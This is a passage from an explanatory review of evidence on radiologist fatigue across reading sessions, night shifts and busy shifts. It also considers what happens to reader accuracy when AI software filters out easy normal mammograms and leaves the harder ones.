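Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reconcile them differently, suggesting that English readers may recall women so readily at first that the women they later stop recalling have only minimal signs of cancer. Readers who became stricter would then miss few additional cancers in England but more in Norway. The researchers add that the comparison is rough because the women's risk of cancer differs and because England invites women for screening every three years and Norway every two.

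It is less certain why the criterion would tighten during a session. According to the 2025 review, the psychologist A. Craig reanalysed 30 vigilance studies in 1978 and argued that observers overestimate how often targets occur at first, then report fewer as they correct their estimate with experience. Backmann and colleagues similarly suggest that a long run of normal mammograms lowers the reader's expectation of finding a cancer in the next one.

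### How a reader decides to stop looking

The multiple-decision model accounts for both the stricter criterion and the faster reading, whereas a stricter criterion alone does not explain the change in speed. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) developed the model in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* to explain how people search when targets are rare.

In the model, a mammogram reader first forms an impression of the whole image, which guides where they look. Experts can sometimes tell within a quarter of a second that an image contains something abnormal. The reader then selects a region, such as a pale patch near the edge of the breast, and judges it against the criterion. If the evidence is strong enough, the reader reports a suspected cancer. Otherwise, the reader dismisses the region and selects another. The search continues until it reaches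 the quitting threshold, where the reader gives up and calls the exam normal.

A reader with a strict criterion may look straight at a visible cancer and dismiss it, and a reader with a low quitting threshold may stop searching before reaching it. Wolfe and Van Wert found that when targets were rarer, observers used a stricter criterion and gave up sooner on images without a target. Their d′ and the time they took to find a target did not change.

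Taylor-Phillips and colleagues propose that a long session likewise lowers the quitting threshold, so readers spend less time on each exam, and tightens the criterion, so they recall fewer women. They acknowledge that other explanations could also fit the data.

Using Norwegian data, Backmann and colleagues estimated that shorter reading times accounted for 17% of the effect of position on detected cancers and 8% of its effect on false alarms. Most of the rest was probably due to a stricter criterion. English readers spent longer on each case than Norwegian ones, which may be why reading faster reduced their accuracy less.

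Researchers know less about what sets the quitting threshold in a clinic. In laboratory models, observers adjust it when they learn that they have missed a target. A screening reader may wait years to learn of a miss, or never learn of it. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022), in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, proposed that people without such feedback rely on how long their successful searches take. In their experiments, the average time to find a target influenced when observers gave up. Filtering might not change that cue much, because almost all the cancers on a filtered list were also on the unfiltered one.

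### Self-paced reading of mostly easy cases

Screening differs from Mackworth's task in ways that probably protect readers. A mammogram stays on the screen for as long as the reader wants, whereas the double jump of the clock hand lasted only an instant. Broadbent had concluded by 1971 that detections do not decline when signals persist. Readers in both countries also set their own pace and chose when to take breaks.

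Readers' control over their own pace may matter a good deal. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study of 22 baggage screeners at an international airport, who controlled the timing of each image themselves. Their performance showed little sign of declining over time when the workload was low or medium, but it did decline when the workload was high. A department that set a fast quota for a filtered list could take away some of the protection that the English and Norwegian readers had.

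Another limitation is that readers could stop when they felt tired, so those who reached a 150th case were mostly people who felt able to go on. Restricting the analysis to long sessions does not remove this selection effect. The 2024 results are therefore good evidence for letting readers continue when they want to, as Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend, but weaker evidence for expecting everyone to read 200 cases at a sitting.

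The caseloads were also ordinary. If software had tagged the English exams in the German proportions, about 113 of every 200 would have been tagged normal, with the other 87 scattered among them. On a filtered list, all 200 would be exams without that tag. At the German reading speeds, they would take about 3.7 hours, compared with 2.8 hours for an ordinary 200. No reader in either study worked through a session like that.

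Demanding exams may tire readers sooner. Backmann and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which 13 radiologists read batches of 40 tomosynthesis exams and blinked more after about 20 exams, or roughly 23 minutes. Blinking is a sign of fatigue and doesn't measure accuracy, but readers have also lost sensitivity as they worked through some laboratory test sets with many abnormal cases.

A department could instead use the filter to shorten its sessions. More of the reading would then happen early in a session, when readers recall the highest share of women. Based on the fitted English rates, a first reader recalls an average of about 4.3% of women over a session of 40 cases and 4.0% over a session of 100. Removing the easy normal exams would probably raise the recall rate by much more than this small difference.

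## Do readers make more errors late in the day, at night or on busy shifts?

Norwegian breast radiologists spend only about 9% of their working time reading screening exams, so many reading sessions must begin after hours of other work. To study the effect of those hours, researchers have tested radiologists before and after a day's work and searched hospital records for errors made late in the day, at night or on busy shifts. All of the evidence comes from laboratory test sets or ordinary caseloads, not caseloads filtered to leave only difficult exams.

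### Before and after a day's work

Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2010), in *Long radiology workdays reduce detection and accommodation accuracy*, showed 40 readers the same 60 bone exams twice, once before any clinical reading and once after a day of it. Half of the readers were residents (doctors training in radiology), and half of the exams showed a fracture. Accuracy, measured by the area under the curve (AUC), fell from 0.885 before work to 0.852 after it. The AUC is the probability that a reader finds a randomly chosen abnormal exam more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so readers would have ranked such a pair wrongly 11.5% of the time before work and 14.8% after it.

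In the simple model with two bell curves, this is a fall in d′ from about 1.70 to 1.48. Over a session of 200 screening exams in Norway, d′ barely changed. Readers therefore seem to get worse at telling abnormal exams from normal ones after a full working day, but mostly become stricter during a single session. But the tasks were too different for a close comparison. Krupinski also told Diagnostic Imaging, in *Radiologists' Diagnostic Accuracy Drops as Day Goes On*, that the end-of-day difference was small and the sample "just sufficient" to detect it.

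The readers also focused less accurately after work and reported more fatigue and eye strain. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* (Krupinski, 2014) adds that eye-tracking on some of the exams found that readers took longer to first look at the fracture, whether or not they reported it. Eye strain is a plausible cause of the misses, but Taylor-Phillips and Stinton point out that nobody tested whether the readers with the most strain or fatigue lost the most accuracy. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that residents' detection of fractures declined more than that of fully trained radiologists. The review also notes that some studies from the 1970s and 1980s found that readers detected fewer lung nodules at the end of the day, while others found no change.

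The team then repeated the experiment with chest CT, which produces a stack of cross-sections that the reader scrolls through. In *Do Long Radiology Workdays Affect Nodule Detection in Dynamic CT Interpretation?* (Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues, 2012), 22 radiologists and 22 residents looked for lung nodules in 100 short sequences, half of which contained a single nodule. Accuracy was again lower after work (P = 0.02). An interim report, *CT Interpretation*, reported a drop from 0.73 to 0.66 on a version of the AUC that also requires the reader to locate the nodule correctly, but the difference was not yet statistically significant.

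In the accuracy test, the images scrolled past at a preset speed, so a tired reader could not slow down. In a separate test, readers navigated freely through ten sequences that all contained a nodule, and they found it as quickly after work as before. Krupinski and colleagues suggest that actively handling the images may reduce the effects of fatigue. That fits the evidence that fatigue affects people less when they set their own pace, but the free-navigation test measured only time, so the readers' accuracy may still have fallen.

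Both experiments used the same type of test before and after work, so harder late cases do not explain the decline. The experiments cannot show what caused it, because by evening a radiologist has spent hours focusing on a screen, made many decisions and been awake since morning. Removing easy cases could reduce screen time and the number of decisions, but it would not change how long the reader had been awake.

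### Recalls by the hour

Clinical records from Rhode Island suggest that the time of day affects some readers more than others. The psychologist Michael Bernstein and two colleagues at Brown University analysed 97,671 screening exams (AuntMinnie, *Time of day may increase odds of DBT recalls*). Eighteen radiologists had read them over nearly two years (Hall, 2022, *Study Looks at Recall Rates for Digital Breast Tomosynthesis and Digital Mammography*). More than 40,000 of the exams were tomosynthesis, which gives the reader hundreds of images, compared with four in an ordinary mammogram.

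Among radiologists with five years' experience or less, the odds of recalling a woman after tomosynthesis rose by 11.5% with each hour of the day, according to *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* (2022), a release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The study found no evidence of an increase among more experienced radiologists with either type of exam.

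The overall recall rate for tomosynthesis was 9%. If a less experienced reader recalled 9% of women at noon, the 11.5% hourly increase would give about 6% at 8 a.m. and 13% at 4 p.m. Nearly all the extra recalls would be false alarms, because at most a handful of women in every 1,000 screened have cancer.

This is the opposite of what happened in England and Norway, where readers flagged fewer women as a session went on. Both findings can be true, since a reader may start a fresh session at 4 p.m. Ana Lourenco, one of the investigators, suggests that experienced radiologists recognise much of what they see automatically, while newer ones have to reason it through and tire sooner. If that is right, a list without easy exams would probably be hardest on new readers. But the same pattern would appear if the women who came in the afternoon were harder to assess, or if newer radiologists read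 their most difficult exams last. Time of day also doesn't measure how long a reader has been at work. And with only 18 radiologists, a few individuals could have produced much of the difference between the two experience groups.

### Long shifts

The largest study of shift length comes from teleradiology, in which radiologists read exams remotely for many hospitals. In *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy*, Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues (2018) traced 4,294 major discrepancies among 2.9 million exams read in 2015 to the shifts on which they occurred. A discrepancy is a disagreement between the first report and a later review, and a quality committee had confirmed each one. Discrepancies were more common late in a shift and peaked between the 10th and 12th hours.

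The abstract says that errors occurred an average of 8.97 hours into a shift. Health Imaging's *Long hours, high volumes escalate likelihood of radiologist error* gives the same average and standard deviation for the length of shifts with errors, compared with an average of 7.98 hours for shifts without errors. The two accounts can hardly both be right, because the typical error would then have occurred in the last minute of the shift. Health Imaging's version seems more likely.

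Shifts with a major discrepancy were also much busier, with an average of 119 exams compared with 68 for all shifts. That looks like strong evidence against heavy workloads, but a busy shift has more errors simply because it has more exams. If every exam carried the same small risk, a shift with 120 exams would be about twice as likely to include an error as a shift with 60. The average volume of the shifts with errors would then be roughly

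m + s²/m,

where m is the average volume of all shifts and s is the standard deviation. With the published values of 67.6 and 60.24, this comes to 121. Shifts with errors were therefore about as busy as they would have been if volume had no effect on the risk per exam. A similar calculation puts the expected length of a shift with an error at about 8.9 hours, close to the 8.97 observed. The peak after the tenth hour is harder to explain away, unless radiologists also read more exams in those hours.

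Smaller studies have avoided the problem by comparing error rates. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe research on residents working overnight, whose rate of major discrepancies was 2% in the last two hours of the shift and 1% before that.

### Nights

*Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments* (Patel, Pizzitola and colleagues, 2020) compared day and night reading by 32 radiologists in fellowships, the specialist training that follows residency. Senior colleagues reviewed all 10,090 of their off-hours CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. The fellows made errors that affected patients' care in 2.0% of daytime scans and 3.0% of night-time scans. During night assignments, the rate rose from 2.5% in the first half to 3.7% in the second. If it had stayed at 2.5%, the fellows would have made about 200 night-time errors instead of 240.

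Heavy workload probably does not explain the difference, because the fellows had less work per hour at night, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists make significantly more mistakes on the night shift*. Fischer (2020) reports that they also had 11 hours off before starting. They may not have slept during that time, however, and even someone who slept during the day has to read at an hour when the body would normally be asleep. The patients may also have differed, since those scanned at 4 a.m. are often more seriously ill.

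*The Effects of Fatigue from Overnight Shifts on Radiology Search Patterns* (Hanna, Zygmont and colleagues, 2018) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which exam difficulty was the same in both sessions. Twelve radiologists each read the same 20 bone X-rays twice, once near the end of a normal working day and once after a nine-hour night shift. Fifteen of the X-rays showed a fracture. The average AUC was 0.926 in the daytime session and 0.806 after the night shift, when 11 of the 12 readers did worse.

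The tired readers found 108 of 180 fractures instead of 124, and raised 7 false alarms on 60 normal X-rays instead of 4. Both kinds of error increased, so a stricter criterion cannot explain the change, and d′ fell from about 2.0 to 1.4. The tired readers also took 45% longer per case, whereas readers in the screening studies sped up as the session went on, so slower reading should not be taken as a sign of greater care.

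Krupinski's daytime session took place at 4 p.m., when the readers were already no longer at their best. The experiment therefore measured how much worse they were after a night shift than at the end of a working day, and the gap might have been larger if they had been rested for the daytime session. But the experiment involved only 12 readers and 20 cases, and none of the readers had to keep up with a real worklist.

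The difference between day and night is much smaller in the records of a large American teleradiology company. In *Daytime, evening, and overnight*, Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.9 million exams that hospitals had later reviewed. For common exams such as X-rays and ordinary CT, the rate of major discrepancies was 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight. For advanced exams (MRI and CT of the blood vessels), it was 0.15% by day and 0.23% overnight. The abstract also reports that the daytime risk for common exams was 0.57 times the overnight risk, but the raw rates give a ratio of about 0.93. The 0.57 presumably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for other factors.

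Overnight reading thus added about 8 discrepancies per 10,000 advanced exams but only about 1 per 10,000 common ones. If a filter removed the easy exams from a night shift, more of the remaining work might be advanced exams, where overnight reading adds the most discrepancies. These results do not independently confirm the earlier teleradiology study. The two papers share several authors and both include exams from 2015, so some of the data may be the same.

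### Studies that find no night-time decline

In contrast, *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that senior radiologists in Shanghai corrected a smaller share of junior colleagues' emergency reports in the second half of a shift than in the first. This difference was statistically significant for both day and night shifts. The overall correction rate was 25.1% by day and 21.9% at night, a difference that could be due to chance.

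The second half of the night was quiet, with about 10 reports an hour instead of 30, and the junior radiologists had rested for at least 24 hours before a night shift. However, the senior radiologists who reviewed their reports also worked shifts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these reviewers may have become less thorough as they tired, in which case fewer corrections would mean more errors went unnoticed.

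*Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) examined 993 overnight CT and MRI exams from three weeks in Nottingham, all of which a consultant had checked the next morning. The rate of discrepancies between residents and consultants did not differ significantly from hour to hour. Pooling the published hourly counts gives a rate of 14.8% before 2 a.m. and 14.1% after. Only 56 of the discrepancies could have changed a patient's treatment, too few to rule out a modest rise in serious errors.

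The table brings together the comparisons that report error rates.

| Source | Comparison | Earlier or by day | Later or at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Day and night | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Patel and colleagues | First and second half of the night | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues, common exams | Day and overnight | 0.13% | 0.14% |
| Zhou and colleagues, advanced exams | Day and overnight | 0.15% | 0.23% |
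| Wu and colleagues | Day and night | 25.1% | 21.9%, not significant |
| Wu and colleagues | First and second half of the night | 22.9% | 19.1% |
| Dean and colleagues | Before and after 2 a.m. | 14.8% | 14.1%, not significant |

The error rates range from about one in 800 exams to one in four, a gap too large to be explained by differences in skill. The investigators counted different things, from major errors confirmed by a committee to any correction that might affect treatment. Rates can therefore be compared safely only within a study, and only if reviewers were equally likely to catch daytime and nighttime errors.

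There are other exceptions. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* (Aquino, Shah and Kaplan, 2025) describes a children's radiology department where colleagues identified the fewest errors and other learning points in exams read between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., even though each radiologist read the most exams per hour then. The rate was highest between 5 and 10 p.m. In Finland, *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* found no significant difference between morning, evening and night.

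*Reporting Discrepancy Resolved by Findings and Time*, an analysis of 2,947 ankle X-rays, found more discrepancies outside normal working hours, when doctors were reporting fewer films. But the investigators did not know how long each doctor had been working. On balance, night work probably makes readers less accurate, particularly towards the end of a shift, but rest, a slower pace and the type of exam seem to hide the effect in some departments.

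### Busy shifts

The most detailed figures on volume come from one American academic hospital. *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024) covers 643 errors made between 2014 and 2020 by neuroradiologists, who specialise in the brain and spine. For shifts of each size, the investigators divided the number of errors by the number of exams read, so that a long shift would not seem more dangerous merely because it included more exams. The overall rate was 2.36 errors per 1,000 exams.

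Ivanovic and colleagues then looked for the cut-offs that best separated low-risk from high-risk shifts, first with two groups, then with three and four. They left out shifts with ten exams or fewer.

| Groups | Exams per shift, with errors per 1,000 exams |
|---|---|
| Two | 11–26: 1.59; 27 or more: 2.58 |
| Three | 11–19: 1.34; 20–28: 1.88; 29 or more: 2.60 |
| Four | 11–24: 1.59; 25–66: 2.44; 67–90: 3.03; 91 or more: 2.07 |

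The paper concludes that the error rate on shifts of 67 to 90 exams was "226% higher" than on shifts of 19 or fewer. The rate on the busier shifts, 3.03, was 2.26 times the 1.34 on the lighter ones, so it was 126% higher. That comparison also mixes groups from two different ways of dividing the shifts. When the shifts are divided into four groups, the rate at 67 to 90 exams was 91% higher than in the lowest group. The paper also says that limiting shifts to 19 exams could reduce errors by 57%, but a drop from 2.36 to 1.34 is 43%.

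The corrected differences are still large in relative terms, but busier shifts had only about one more detected error per 1,000 exams than shifts of 26 exams or fewer. The method probably also exaggerates the gap, because trying many cut-offs and keeping the one with the strongest result tends to pick out chance differences. The rate was lower again for shifts of 91 exams or more, which Ivanovic and colleagues attribute to the small number of such shifts.

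The database probably missed most errors. It drew on corrected reports and on a random check of three exams whenever a neuroradiologist was on clinical duty. Ivanovic and colleagues cite major error rates of 2% to 6% in radiology, while the database recorded errors in 0.24% of exams. If this department's true rate was in that range, the database included at most about one error in eight. This would bias comparisons between shifts if the share of errors recorded varied from shift to shift. For example, patients from busy emergency shifts may be more likely to have a second scan that reveals an error, which would make those shifts look worse than they were.

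The analysis also did not adjust for the length of the shift, which could be from 6 to 12 hours. Twenty-six exams is more than four an hour over a 6-hour shift, but only about two an hour over a 12-hour shift. The extra errors on busy shifts could therefore come from reading too fast, working too long or both.

Other evidence on volume is mixed. Wildman-Tobriner and colleagues found "nearly threefold higher odds of a miss" when residents read on busier shifts, Radiology Business reports, and the odds also rose at busy moments within a shift. That points to time pressure more than accumulated fatigue. But *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy*, an Australian study of the staff who take the images, found no significant change in accuracy when workload rose by almost half from one shift to the next. An earlier analysis of the neuroradiology data, *Impact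 of Shift Volume on Neuroradiology Diagnostic Errors*, found an average of 46.6 exams on shifts with an error and 34.1 on the others. Shifts with more exams have more chances for an error, so the first figure would be about 45 even if volume had no effect on the risk per exam.

### Why a limit on exams does not carry over

Ivanovic and colleagues recommend limiting neuroradiologists to between 19 and 26 exams per shift, based on shifts with an ordinary mix of easy and hard exams. They could not measure the complexity of more than 250,000 exams, and they suspect that the busiest shifts had more simple ones, such as normal head CTs. If so, readers made more errors per exam on busy shifts even though the exams were easier, and the effect of volume at a fixed difficulty may be larger than the published figures. Difficulty matters in this department, where misread exams had also taken longer to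 read, according to AuntMinnie's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume*.

*Radiologist burnout* defines workload as the number, size and complexity of exams in a given time. *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours* (Bruls and Kwee, 2020) weighted each exam at a Dutch hospital by the time, complexity and resources it required. Between January 2007 and January 2020, monthly on-call exams fell from 2,980 to 2,740, but the weighted workload rose by 62% because CT scans had replaced many X-rays. A limit based on the number of exams would have missed this increase.

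A filter would change the mix in a similar way, but much faster. Suppose a neuroradiologist reads 60 exams per shift and software clears 57% of them, the share that PRAIM's software tagged as normal. The 26 exams it could not clear are within the recommended limit, but if they took longer than average by the same proportion as in PRAIM, they would take as long as 34 ordinary ones. The shift would be shorter than before, but not equivalent to the 26-exam shifts on which Ivanovic and colleagues based their limit.

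The error rate per exam would also be misleading. Suppose readers make 24 errors in 10,000 ordinary exams, 20 of them in the 4,330 exams that the software would leave for them. After filtering, the same readers would make 4 fewer errors, but their rate would rise from 2.4 to 4.6 per 1,000 exams. A department that compared the two rates could conclude that its readers had become more tired, even though their performance on each exam had not changed.

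## Does accuracy hold when every case is difficult?

To tell whether readers get worse as they work through a filtered list or just face harder exams, researchers would have to compare equally difficult cases read early and late in a session. No one appears to have done this with a filtered clinical caseload. The closest substitute is the enriched test set, which is used in research and has far more abnormal or difficult cases than a typical clinical caseload.

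### Test sets with few easy cases

Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, re-analysed six studies that used such sets and estimated how performance changed from the start of a session to the end. They merged two of the mammography studies, which left five datasets. Between 41% and 76% of the cases in each set were abnormal. The original investigators had other aims, such as comparing two types of display.

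| Cases in one session | Sensitivity (percentage points) | Specificity (percentage points) | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chest CTs | −41 | +3, not significant | −9% |
| 100 chest X-rays | −8 | +5, not significant | Not recorded |
| 60 bone X-rays | −1, not significant | +27 | −18% |
| 50 mammograms | −7, not significant | +7, not significant | −23% |
| 27 mammograms | +15 | +8 | −16% |

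The paper reports 8 to 22 readers per study, but the bone X-rays and chest CTs come from Krupinski's workday experiments, which had 40 and 44 readers. In every set with timings, readers sped up as they went on, as readers did in England and Norway.

Accuracy changed in different ways across the studies. The chest X-ray readers lost some sensitivity and may have gained some specificity, as would happen if they applied a stricter criterion for calling an exam abnormal. In the sessions of 27 mammograms, readers improved on both measures, so they got better at telling cancers from harmless findings. The set consisted of 66 cancers and 94 difficult cases without cancer, and the result is the best evidence here that people can read a short run of hard cases without becoming less accurate.

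Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that sensitivity may rise at first, level off by about the 50th case and be falling by about the 100th. But the early part of that curve comes from mammograms and the late part from chest images, so its shape could equally reflect differences between the tasks.

Readers of the bone X-rays saw 30 easier cases first and then 30 harder ones. They gave their highest confidence score to 70% of the fractures among the first 25 cases but to only 38% among the last ten. The harder X-rays could explain most of that drop. After adjustment for difficulty, detection of fractures held steady while specificity rose by 27 points. All the normal X-rays in the set were difficult, so readers may have learned during the session which harmless features could pass for a fracture. The size of the gain is doubtful, however, because every reader saw the easier half first, so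 the statistical model had to separate the effect of position from the effect of difficulty.

Eye-tracking from the 50-mammogram sessions suggests that readers who speed up still search as well but spend less time judging what they find. Their eyes reached the abnormality as quickly at the end of a session as at the beginning, but they looked at each suspicious spot for 0.6 seconds less. That is a large cut, since they typically spent 1.8 seconds on a lesion they reported and 1.6 seconds on one they dismissed.

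### The steep fall on chest CT

The 41-point fall in sensitivity on chest CT is far larger than anything in the screening studies, and a stricter criterion alone would not easily explain it. If a reader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85% became stricter about what counts as a nodule, but no worse at telling nodules from normal tissue, specificity would rise by about 13 points by the time sensitivity had dropped to 39%. It actually rose by 3. Readers also gave the lowest possible score, meaning they were confident that nothing was there, to 41% of the nodules in the last 25 cases, up from 10% in the first 25. This suggests that they had often not noticed the nodule.

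The preset scrolling speed and the limited time for each case probably made the decline steeper. Readers had to find a small nodule in a moving stack of 20 cross-sections. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues point out that this task combined several conditions that earlier research had linked to larger vigilance decrements: rapid events, a heavy memory load and a faint target.

A filtered mammography list would meet some of these conditions. Readers would probably have to hold more in memory, because they settle many doubtful exams by comparing them with earlier ones. More of the normal exams would contain something that resembles a cancer, though the cancers themselves would be no fainter than before. But cases would arrive more slowly. At the speeds in the German PRAIM study, a reader would finish about 54 exams an hour after filtering, compared with 70 before.

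The CT experiment also used only a few case orders, and the re-analysis did not adjust for how hard each scan was. If the faintest nodules happened to come late in those orders, sensitivity would have fallen even with fresh readers. None of the six studies was designed to measure change over a session, and the investigators did not correct for running many statistical tests.

People may also behave differently in a laboratory. In their 2024 study of English screening, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues argue that research participants know a missed cancer will not harm a patient. They cite evidence that performance in experiments does not reflect performance in the clinic, a discrepancy known as the laboratory effect. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe the relationship between laboratory and clinical performance as variable, so subtracting a fixed amount from a laboratory result would not reliably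 correct it.

The English data give some reason to think that the test conditions contributed to the decline in the CT study. Theories of vigilance and of how prevalence affects a reader's expectations both predict a larger decline when targets are rare. Cancers were about 1% of the English caseload and nodules were in half of the CT cases, yet the English readers showed no significant loss of sensitivity over 200 cases. But most of those 200 cases were easy, so the two studies differ in difficulty as well as setting, and comparing them cannot show which difference mattered more.

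Some clinical evidence comes from work in which every exam is long. CT colonography scans the bowel for cancers and for polyps that may turn into cancers. *Computed tomographic colonography* reports that radiologists' detection rate fell by roughly 40% once they had read five or more of these scans in a day. At one of the two centres, the average time per scan also fell, from 19.9 minutes for the first to 16.4 after five or more. At the other centre, it stayed the same.

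Five scans at that pace take about an hour and a half, long enough to read about 80 of the mammograms that PRAIM's software left untagged. The result for days with many scans is the most worrying clinical finding for anyone planning a list of difficult exams, although those days may have differed from others in the patients' risk or the radiologists' other work. The radiologists who spent longest on scans they called negative also found the most disease, without a larger share of false alarms. This suggests that hurried reading caused some of the misses.

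### Pace is a separate demand from difficulty

Airport security lets researchers study pace under real working conditions. Baggage screeners search X-ray images for weapons and other prohibited items, and software adds fake threats to some of the images so the airport can calculate a hit rate. European rules limit screeners to 20 minutes at a time. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) compared 22 screeners at an international airport who could work for up to an hour at a time over four months with 19 who kept to the usual limit. The screeners took less than four seconds per image on average.

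The screeners' performance declined only when the load was high. I roughly estimate from the published odds ratios that, at a load one standard deviation above the average, screeners found about 87% of the fake threats early in a session (one standard deviation below the average time on task) and about 81% late in it (one standard deviation above). At every level of load, screeners also worked faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as time went on.

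Buser and colleagues argue that these results count against both traditional explanations for the vigilance decrement. If boredom caused the misses, the decline should have been worst when screeners had few bags to inspect. If screeners had run out of mental resources, they should not have become faster. The researchers prefer the newer dynamic-allocation resource theory, in which people protect their remaining resources by speeding up and reporting fewer targets. The theory would predict that readers working through a list of difficult exams start to speed up and report fewer findings before they are exhausted.

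The study measured load as the number of images per minute, regardless of content, so it does not show that difficult images cause a decline. Screeners also influenced their own load. Someone who hurried would have processed more bags per minute and probably missed more threats, so haste could explain part of the association.

By this measure, a filter reduces the load on a mammography reader if the department allows enough time for each exam. If managers kept the old quota of about 70 exams an hour, readers would have 51 seconds for exams on which German radiologists spent an average of 67 seconds. Those readers would be closer to the busy screeners, and would also be reading harder images.

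A much larger study found a decline at ordinary loads too. In *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024) analysed 642,035 images with fake threats, inspected by 1,482 screeners at a European airport. The hit rate fell with time on task even in sessions of 25 minutes or less, and fell faster when the load was high. But the effect was tiny. At average load, one standard deviation of extra time on task would lower an 86% hit rate by about 0.3 of a percentage point. With only 22 screeners, Buser and colleagues could easily have missed a decline that small.

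In both studies, differences between individual screeners were much larger than the effects of time or load. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners viewed only 15% of images under high load. They could also stop when they felt tired, like the English mammography readers. Those who answered a survey said on average that continuing became difficult after about 39 minutes and that the best session length was about 32 minutes.

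### Are the exams that defeat software hard for people too?

This matters for a filtered caseload only if the software leaves radiologists the exams they find hard. Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands tested this in 2025 with 41,469 Dutch screening mammograms from 2003 to 2018. Their software estimated the probability of cancer in each exam and the uncertainty of that estimate. They simulated a system in which the software decided the exams with low uncertainty and two radiologists read the rest. According to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, radiologists would have read 61.9% of the exams, with almost no change in recalls or cancers detected.

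The software had an AUC of 0.87 on exams where its result was uncertain, compared with 0.96 on the rest. Radiologists "also made more mistakes" on the uncertain exams, Verboom says in Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, which describes "some overlap" between the exams that are difficult for the software and those that are difficult for radiologists. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have an uncertain result, and dense tissue is a known problem for human readers too.

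The size of the overlap is hard to determine. Double reading found 88.9% of the cancers among the exams the software was certain about, but neither article gives the equivalent figure for the uncertain ones. A calculation from the other published numbers gives about 64% if radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, the rate reported for the test half of the data, and about 88% if they detected 8.0 per 1,000, the rate implied by the 332 screen-detected cancers in the whole dataset. The loss of sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from serious to none, and some of the extra mistakes may have been needless recalls.

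Unlike PRAIM's filter, Verboom's would not raise the prevalence of cancer among the exams left for radiologists, because the software would also recall women itself when it was confident that they had cancer. These women would make up 19% of all the women recalled. The exams left for radiologists included 8.6 cancers per 1,000, compared with 9.8 per 1,000 among the exams the software decided, though chance could explain the difference. Radiologists would no longer see the obvious cancers or the obvious normal exams, and would have no higher prevalence to keep them alert.

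Other evidence also suggests only a partial overlap between the exams that are difficult for software and those that are difficult for humans. *BI-RADS prediction of mammographic masses using uncertainty information* (2025) tested a model that scores breast masses and estimates its own uncertainty. Its uncertainty resembled human uncertainty in some instances and differed in others. A filtered list will include many exams that are difficult only for the software, like the cancer-free Norwegian mammograms that two models had scored as high-risk. The list will be less difficult for readers than an enriched test set of exams that researchers chose because people find them hard.

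### Slow exams and misread exams

Reading time roughly indicates which exams people find hard. In one American hospital, Ivanovic and colleagues compared 564 brain and spine exams that neuroradiologists had misread with 1,019 they had read correctly, drawn from the same radiologists and the same types of scan. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology* reports that the misread exams took an average of 16.3 minutes to read and the others 14.8.

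The difference was small. The standard deviation within each group was about 17 minutes, so the two groups overlapped almost completely. The association did not appear at weekends. The investigators measured time from the completion of the previous report, so the reading times included any phone calls or coffee breaks. They suggest that complex exams and interruptions may explain the link. Both explanations are plausible, and an interruption could cause an error as well as lengthen the reading.

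These results do not necessarily contradict the bowel-scan study, in which slower radiologists found more, because the two studies made different comparisons. The neuroradiology study compared different exams read by the same person. In that comparison, a long reading is often a sign of a hard exam, and telling readers to speed up would not make the exam easier. The bowel-scan study compared different people reading similar exams, so a long reading is more likely to be a sign of care.

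### Measuring the effort of a hard case

The evidence that pathologists' pupils widen on harder slides comes from a small experiment. Brunyé, Eddy and colleagues (2016), in *Pupil diameter changes reflect difficulty and diagnostic accuracy during medical image interpretation*, recorded the pupils of 22 pathologists as they each read 12 digitised breast biopsies and rated every case from 1 (easiest) to 6 (hardest). Recordings from 21 participants, most of them trainees, were usable. Average pupil diameter rose steadily with the rating and was 4.6% larger on the hardest cases than on the easiest. The effect remained after adjusting for screen brightness.

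That difference appeared in the first tenth of the reading and changed little afterwards, so harder cases seem to take more effort throughout. The range of effort is probably wider in practice than in the experiment, because the researchers left out the slides that pathologists consistently rate as very difficult.

More effort did not mean worse performance. When pathologists looked at the part of a difficult slide that mattered most for the diagnosis, their pupils widened before a correct diagnosis and narrowed before a wrong one. Brunyé and colleagues interpret this brief widening as a sign of focused attention. If they are right, a reader whose pupils stay wide through a difficult list may be coping well, and a drop in effort on the difficult cases would be the warning sign.

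*Zoom behavior during visual search modulates pupil diameter* also found larger pupils on slides with higher difficulty ratings. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* describes research in which medical students reported more mental effort when they viewed stacks of cross-sections, and had wider pupils the longer they searched. All of these experiments measured effort during a case, and none compared a session of hard cases with a mixed one to see whether the effort adds up to fatigue.

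### Does a hard case harm the next one?

The argument that easy normal exams give readers a rest holds only if the strain of one case carries over to the next. No published experiment appears to have tested this by showing the same exam to some readers after an easy case and to others after a hard one. However, there is evidence that successive cases influence each other in other ways.

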